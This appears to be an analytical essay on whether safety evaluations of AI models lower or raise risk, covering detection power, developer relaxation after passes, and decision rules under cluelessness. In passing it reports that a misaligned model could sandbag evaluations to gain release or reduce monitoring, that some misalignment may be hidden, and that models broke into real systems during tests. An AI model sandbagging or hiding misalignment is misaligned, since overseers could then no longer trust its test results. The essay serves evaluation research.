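In the wide case, the net effect now runs from +0.012*pH* to +0.576*pH*. The lower bound rises by 0.448*pH*, while the upper bound barely changes because relaxation did little harm there. The guarantee must hold almost completely, because with the inputs that produce the lower bound, evaluation adds risk again once people give up more than about 2% of their caution.

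One reason to adopt such a rule is that passing an evaluation can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. An earlier analysis had found that the model's results on substitute tasks only weakly confirmed that it lacked the stealth abilities of top humans in real use.

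One-sided use might also improve detection. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that a misaligned model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. If a pass never led to less monitoring, a model would have less reason to hide its abilities, though it could still do so to avoid the extra precautions that follow an alarm.

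#### Passes as a licence to proceed

Many safety policies exist to let a developer proceed after a model passes its evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's original policy, which other leading companies imitated, used test results to set a model's risk level and the safeguards it needed before release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection. A rule that passing an evaluation must not affect a developer's decisions would remove much of the purpose of such a policy.

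One-sided use would also lose benefits, which the net effect leaves out because its formula counts only harm. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release a model, testing the model and releasing it only after a pass was worth 3.55 units to the company. If the company would have held the model back without a test, then under one-sided use it never releases the model and gives up those 3.55 units. The public avoids 20 units of expected harm but loses whatever it would have gained from the model, which had an 85.5% chance of being harmless and passing. If a harmless model were worth more than about 23 units to the public, the public would also be better off if the company released the model after a pass.

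A developer can limit this harm by keeping a fixed set of safeguards on every model and using passes only to decide whether to add more. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in 2026 by keeping the protections first used for Opus 4 on all the company's models, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi regards the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments, so *k* would stay near zero only as long as Anthropic chose. A developer could also treat a pass as valid only for the conditions tested, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system tested with restricted access may pose different risks once it has more powerful tools or different users.

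Companies may not always be running the safeguards they have adopted. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover some of its contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This shows that a promise never to drop a precaution needs checking, although the lapse did not result from a passed evaluation. A company that can never drop a precaution may also adopt fewer of them, which would bring back some of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

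### What to measure first

Better measurements would narrow the range by different amounts, depending on which quantity is measured. In the wide case, the gap between the lowest and highest net effect is 1.01*pH*. The table shows how large the gap would be if someone learned one quantity exactly. The remaining gap also depends on the value found.

| Quantity learned exactly | Remaining gap, as a share of *pH* |
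|---|---|
| Detection power (*d*) | 0.57–0.64 |
| Counterfactual caution (*c*) | 0.60–0.61 |
| Response (*a*) | 0.58–0.97 |
| Relaxation (*k*) | 0.62–1.00 |

Learning *d* or *c* would remove about 40% of the gap whatever its true value, while learning *a* or *k* might remove almost none. Since nobody can observe *c* after a test, *d* is the best quantity to measure first. In the wide case, no single measurement would determine whether the net effect is positive or negative. But if cautious actors respond more and relax less, showing that *d* is above one half would be enough to determine this.

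Showing that *d* is above one half does not take many trials. Auditors who did not know which systems were flawed could show it with 95% confidence, for systems of that kind, by catching five out of five with planted flaws, or 15 out of 20. They would also need to examine harmless systems to show that they were not flagging everything. The result might still not hold for natural flaws. With its best tool, the automated investigator built by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models but did much worse on the hardest.

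Real incidents avoid this problem, but there are few of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which it discovered while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other incidents as serious.

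The first search therefore caught three of the four known incidents. *R-BED* recommends reporting such counts with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains valid for small samples. Here the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the count barely narrows down the search's true detection rate. Following a quick search with a much broader one is still useful because it shows what the quick search missed, and the counts would become informative if companies pooled them.

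Someone who starts by regarding every probability from zero to one as reasonable for a hypothesis will still do so after any ordinary piece of evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. The range will therefore never narrow for a person who insists that *d* could be anything and that no exercise provides evidence about real systems.

Relaxation is also worth measuring because a company can change it by changing its rules, though measuring it would narrow the range less. *R-BED* proposes testing human reviewers by recording how often they approve recommendations known to be wrong. An evaluator could similarly give a developer's release team a clean report on a model with a planted danger and record which precautions the team decides to drop. This would measure *k* directly, as long as the team did not know it was an exercise.

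## Whether an undetermined sign is a reason not to act

Reasonable values for detection, response, relaxation and counterfactual caution leave open whether evaluation reduces risk or adds to it. A funder who accepts this might decide that there is no reason to pay for evaluation research. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The evidence supports a range for each quantity, and nobody should narrow it to a single best guess.
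- Some values in those ranges make the net effect positive and others make it negative.
- One option is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable set of values.
- So nobody has a reason, on these grounds, to prefer evaluation research to doing nothing.

DiGiovanni (2026) defends a much broader version in *Cluelessness*. He concludes that impartial altruists, who count everyone's welfare equally across space and time, are not justified in preferring any action to any other. He accepts that there are reasons for and against each action, but thinks nobody can say which way they balance. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, debated his argument for a week in August 2026. The judges of the accompanying competition, who included DiGiovanni, reported in *Results cluelessness critiques competition* that the 76 entries had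 not significantly changed their minds.

### Acting on a best guess

DiGiovanni objects to best guesses because they are arbitrary, not because they are hard to make. If someone has reasons for both a high figure and a low one, and no idea how to weigh them, any single number is as good as many others. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, since the average net effect can switch between positive and negative depending on how someone expresses detection.

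He traces the arbitrariness to what he calls unawareness. Some consequences of an action have not occurred to anyone, and people can imagine others only roughly. For example, "AI takes over" covers many possible worlds, some far worse than others.

Being unable to compare two options is also different from finding them equally good. If evaluation research became a dollar cheaper, a funder who had thought it exactly as good as saving the money would choose the research, but a funder who could not compare the two options before would still be unable to compare them.

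One entrant in the competition replied that everybody is always in this position. Nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, but people eat them without worrying. Forecasters put precise probabilities on wars without knowing all the possible causes, and do better than chance. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so a judgement can be well founded even if the person making it cannot explain why.

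DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. People understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many, so any sensible way of filling the gaps in their knowledge leads to the same conclusion. They have no such record of predicting the effects of advanced AI on the far future. Even forecasters with the best records differ by several orders of magnitude in their estimates of AI risk.

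Nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad, but DiGiovanni thinks it implausible that they cancel out exactly, because each newly discovered effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones. A reader of *Cluelessness* saw this as good news, because if a discovery shows which way an estimate is wrong, people can correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions at once.

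In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take unawareness seriously but do not think it calls for a new way of making decisions. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who, trying to improve the far future, might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill would add a category for "everything I haven't thought of" to the calculation, estimate its value like any other, and choose the option with the best expected result. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that a question can be very hard and still be one that careful investigation could reasonably answer.

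The case against using a best guess is stronger for some quantities than for others. Researchers can estimate detection power by planting flaws, and they could record what release teams do after a model passes. Those estimates may be wrong about real systems, but they are not arbitrary. Counterfactual caution is closer to DiGiovanni's hard cases, because it depends on which laws and company policies would exist if nobody had built evaluations.

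### Whether both signs are reasonable

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that the most important decisions today should depend mainly on their far-future effects. Work to reduce AI risk is one of their main examples, and they show how pessimistic someone would have to be to reject it. Suppose there will be only 100 trillion future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending removes 0.001% of that chance. The spending would then save 10,000 lives on average, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than mosquito nets save.

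They consider that combination of estimates unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable set of estimates would include it, so they do not think plausible imprecision undermines their case. They admit that this second claim is less clear.

Their pessimistic numbers make the work less useful but never harmful. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks they greatly understate how badly such work could backfire. He models one kind of AI safety research by how it changes the probability that each of four futures becomes permanent: a rogue AI imposes its values, benevolent humans impose theirs, malevolent humans impose theirs, or something else happens. The net effect is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the value of that future.

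DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses. The research changes the probability of a rogue-AI future by anything from −0.02 to +0.01. A rogue-AI future is worth between 0 and 1 in his units, and a benevolent human one between 0.2 and 2. He then picks pairs of estimates from within his ranges that differ in only one respect:

| Assumption that changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
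| Value of a future run by benevolent humans falls from 2.0 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of a rogue-AI future goes from −0.005 to +0.005, at the expense of "something else" | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Share of the probability taken from rogue AI that goes to benevolent humans falls from all to a fifth, with the rest going to "something else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the research lowers the probability of a rogue-AI future, which is worth 0.7, by 0.02. Only half of that 0.02 goes to a benevolent human future, and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. So the research does good only if a benevolent human future is worth more than about 1.42, roughly twice as much as the rogue-AI one.

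These results matter only if every guess behind them is reasonable. One reader objected that stories about backfiring often need many unlikely steps, and that failing to find better ones after a serious search is evidence against them. That is a fair challenge to some of DiGiovanni's examples, but evaluations can backfire more simply, when a dangerous system passes and its developer becomes less careful. DiGiovanni mentions that companies might become complacent after adopting the safety measures in his example.

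He could also be right about his examples while Greaves and MacAskill are right about theirs. The case for strong longtermism requires only some way of spending money that does a great deal of good, so it could succeed even if the sign for evaluation research were undetermined.

### Reducing catastrophe risk and improving the future

A funder who cares about the far future needs to know whether evaluation makes an AI catastrophe less likely and whether avoiding that catastrophe would make the future better. In the first pair of estimates in the table, the chance of a rogue-AI future falls by two percentage points in both cases, but the future gets better in one and worse in the other.

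The net-effect formula applies only to the first question, because it assumes that the harm it counts is bad overall. Even perfect knowledge of its inputs would not show whether humans would run the future better than an AI. Likewise, being certain that an AI takeover would be terrible would not show whether evaluations make one less likely.

On the second question, Greaves and MacAskill argue that preventing extinction may not be good if the future would be bad, or if it does not matter whether future people exist. But in the AI catastrophes they have in mind, a long-lasting civilisation exists either way, and the aim is to make it better. This avoids much of the dispute about the value of creating people, but it still assumes that people can tell which civilisation would be better. DiGiovanni disputes this assumption when he allows a benevolent human future to be worth as little as 0.2.

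Many people who decide about evaluations do not need to settle this question. A health minister answerable to people alive today can treat an engineered pandemic as a disaster without a view on how it would affect the next million years. DiGiovanni's argument does not rule out such aims, and he says that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people.

Some philosophers go further and recommend "bracketing", which means basing a decision only on the consequences one is not clueless about. On that view, a funder could set aside the far future and ask whether testing prevents attacks over the next few years. One judge in the competition liked the idea but doubted that its best-justified versions would give much guidance. Donating to prevent malaria also seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

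### What different rules recommend

Under a rule called maximality, one option is preferred to another only if it does better under every reasonable set of values. The rule doesn't favor testing or not testing for any of the four types of danger above, because every range for the net effect includes both positive and negative numbers.

A worst-case rule always gives a verdict, but it depends on what the worst case measures. Someone might look at the most harm that testing could add. Doing nothing adds none, so this version always rejects testing when the sign is undetermined. Someone else might compare the highest expected harm with testing and the highest expected harm without it. Averaging, a third approach, treats every value in each range as equally likely and the quantities as independent. The results, using the ranges from the evidence and shares of *pH*, are:

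| Type of danger | Highest expected harm without testing | Highest expected harm with testing | Average net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that adds modestly to misuse | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.06 |
| Ability that adds greatly to misuse | 0.95 | 0.91 | +0.17 |
| Misalignment that the system does not hide | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.11 |
| Misalignment that the system hides | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.02 |

A funder who worries about total harm would thus support tests for abilities that add greatly to misuse, while one who worries about making things worse would reject them. The two disagree because they imagine different developers. Testing adds the most harm when it leads a cautious developer to stop being cautious. Total harm is greatest when the developer was careless from the start, but testing adds little to that harm because the developer had little caution to lose.

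Greaves and MacAskill draw the same distinction when they discuss people who dislike unknown odds. They think an altruist with that attitude should apply it to how the world turns out, not to the difference the altruist makes, so total harm is the better measure. They also consider the attitude irrational and would presumably prefer averaging, though with considered probabilities instead of equal ones. Different probabilities could easily change the sign of the small negative average for hidden misalignment.

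Research to improve a test can also have an undetermined sign. For modest misuse, the least favourable values in the ranges make such research harmful if relaxation rises by more than about a quarter of a point for each point of detection power. But some evaluation research is preferable to none even under maximality. Work that exposes a test's weaknesses and makes people relax less after a pass reduces expected harm under every set of values in these ranges, as long as it does not weaken their response to alarms. Testing is also preferable to no testing under maximality if a pass never removes a precaution and there is some chance of catching the danger and acting on it.

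#### Whether a few extreme members should block a choice

Under maximality, one dissenting member of the reasonable set can prevent a verdict on which all the others agree. An essay that shared second prize in the competition gives the example of an action worth anything from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Maximality gives no verdict between this action and doing nothing, but it favours the action if even a little evidence rules out the tiny loss.

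The essay argues that options can instead be better to a degree. One measure it suggests for comparing an action with doing nothing, when the action's range includes both signs, is

**degree = (highest value + lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)**

A degree of 1 means the action is fully better, −1 means it is fully worse, and 0 means the possible gain and loss are equal. Given the ranges from the evidence, testing has a degree of about 0.56 for great misuse, 0.32 for unhidden misalignment, 0.18 for modest misuse and −0.09 for hidden misalignment.

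Critics replied that if the set contains whatever the evidence fails to rule out, membership is no reason to give one member more weight than another or to count how many fall on each side. One judge pointed out that maximality is a yes-or-no test of whether to prefer one option to another, and wanted a clearer account of what a partial answer would mean. Another thought the limits of real people's ranges were too fuzzy for them to say even which option was better to some degree.

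Uncertainty about the limits matters more for some risks than for others. If the upper limit on detection power for hidden misalignment rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the estimated net effect would become slightly positive. The 0.75 figure is the share of human teams that found the flaw in the earlier exercise. For large-scale misuse, the estimated net effect would stay clearly positive after small changes to the limits.

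Another flaw in the essay's method for comparing two uncertain actions is that adding the same unrelated prospect to both can reverse their ranking. Suppose option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability assignments, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A ranks higher because the midpoint of its range is higher. If a prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 is added to both, B ranks higher, although the difference between A and B is unchanged under every assignment. Using the range of the differences avoids this, but one judge noted that it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

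Part of the objection to extreme members is that they may not belong in the set. If a funder accepts the earlier assumption that cautious developers respond more to alarms and relax less after passes, the set no longer includes the values most damaging to the case for testing, and even under maximality the funder should test for severe misuse.

The competition's winning essay describes a way to rule out options while keeping every member. Suppose a full testing programme would gain 10 units under one member and lose 10 under another, while a half-hearted programme would gain 3 under the first and lose 6 under the second. The half-hearted programme is not best under either member. Tossing a coin between the full programme and no programme gives an average gain of 5 under the first and an average loss of 5 under the second, which is better than the half-hearted programme in both cases. A funder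 can therefore reject the half-hearted programme without knowing whether testing helps.

The choice between the full programme and none is still unresolved. The essay suggests picking an option that is uniquely best under some member, if we can identify one. One judge considered this weak support because such an option might be terrible under another member.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

If evaluation research is not better than doing nothing, it does not follow that doing nothing is better. Without evaluations, a dangerous system's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95 of *H*, depending on how cautious people would then be. It is also undetermined whether closing an evaluation institute would raise or lower expected harm. DiGiovanni accepts this and does not give inaction special status.

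If a funder doesn't fund evaluations, the money goes to another project or stays in the bank, and trained evaluators find other jobs. Each of these outcomes also has uncertain effects.

An option that is certain to beat inaction is not always the best one. Suppose a funder compares two projects under two sets of assumptions. The first project gains 1 unit under both, while the second gains 10 under one and loses 5 under the other. Only the first is sure to do better than nothing, but maximality doesn't rank either project above the other, because each does better under one set of assumptions. A funder who considers only projects that are sure to beat inaction could therefore overlook equally defensible ones.

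Another reader of *Cluelessness* concluded that the argument makes no difference. If it is wrong, people should carry on as before, and if it is right, no other option is better, so they might as well carry on. Someone replied in the same discussion that the argument casts doubt on the reasons people had for their original choice. DiGiovanni adds that having to choose does not give anyone an impartial reason for what they choose. They may choose for other reasons, and being honest about those reasons should leave them more open to a better option if someone finds one.

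Economists and philosophers have also argued that people who cannot compare options can be exploited. A funder might be unable to compare a testing project with a security project, whether or not the testing project comes with a small bonus. The funder might then swap the testing project and its bonus for the security project, and swap that for the testing project without the bonus. DiGiovanni replies that nothing in the funder's preferences requires the second swap, so the funder can refuse it.

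### Measuring before deciding

Not knowing whether a programme helps or harms can be a reason to gather evidence. Suppose a testing programme will either avert 10 units of harm or add 10, and reasonable estimates of the chance that it helps run from 30% to 70%. The expected value of running it now is between −4 and +4 units. If a study first showed whether the programme would help, the funder could run it only if it did, and the expected value would be between 3 and 7 units before subtracting the cost of the study.

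If the study costs less than 3 units, this plan beats both doing nothing and running the programme immediately under every member of the set. The funder should therefore choose the study under maximality, averaging or either kind of worst-case choice, and does not have to settle which rule is right.

Real studies are less decisive, since even an exact value for one of the four quantities may leave the sign of the net effect undetermined. A study that could not change the decision would waste money, and one that made a weak test look credible might lead people to relax their precautions further.

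*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* mentions the problem of dilation, in which new information can make a range of probabilities wider. People with imprecise beliefs may even pay to avoid learning something.

Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a bet on heads wins 2 units or loses 1. The bet is worth +0.5 units on average. Somebody then reveals that the coin shows heads if a certain theory is true and tails if it is false. If reasonable probabilities for the theory run from 10% to 90%, the probabilities for heads now do too. The bet could be worth as little as −0.7 units on average, so someone who follows a worst-case rule would refuse it. They would also refuse it if told the reverse, that the coin shows tails if the theory is true and heads if it is false. Because they would refuse the bet after either message, they would pay up to 0.5 units beforehand not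 to hear which one is true.

New evidence about evaluations need not widen the range of probabilities, an effect known as dilation. Tests with deliberately planted flaws should usually narrow the range of estimates for how often evaluations detect similar flaws. Dilation is more likely when the interpretation of a result depends on something unknown, such as whether natural flaws resemble planted ones.

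DiGiovanni doubts that learning in general helps an impartial altruist, because someone who studies the problem may later choose differently, and the new choice could have large effects nobody can foresee. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* responds that learning improves decisions in many other fields, and asks why impartial altruism should be so different. It would be odd if trying to become less clueless were no better justified than acting at random.

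DiGiovanni's doubt is more persuasive about the far future than about the harm in the net-effect formula. A funder can compare an evaluation's predicted effects with what developers do next year and correct the estimate if it is wrong, but nobody alive today will be able to check whether a future run by humans turned out better than one run by machines.
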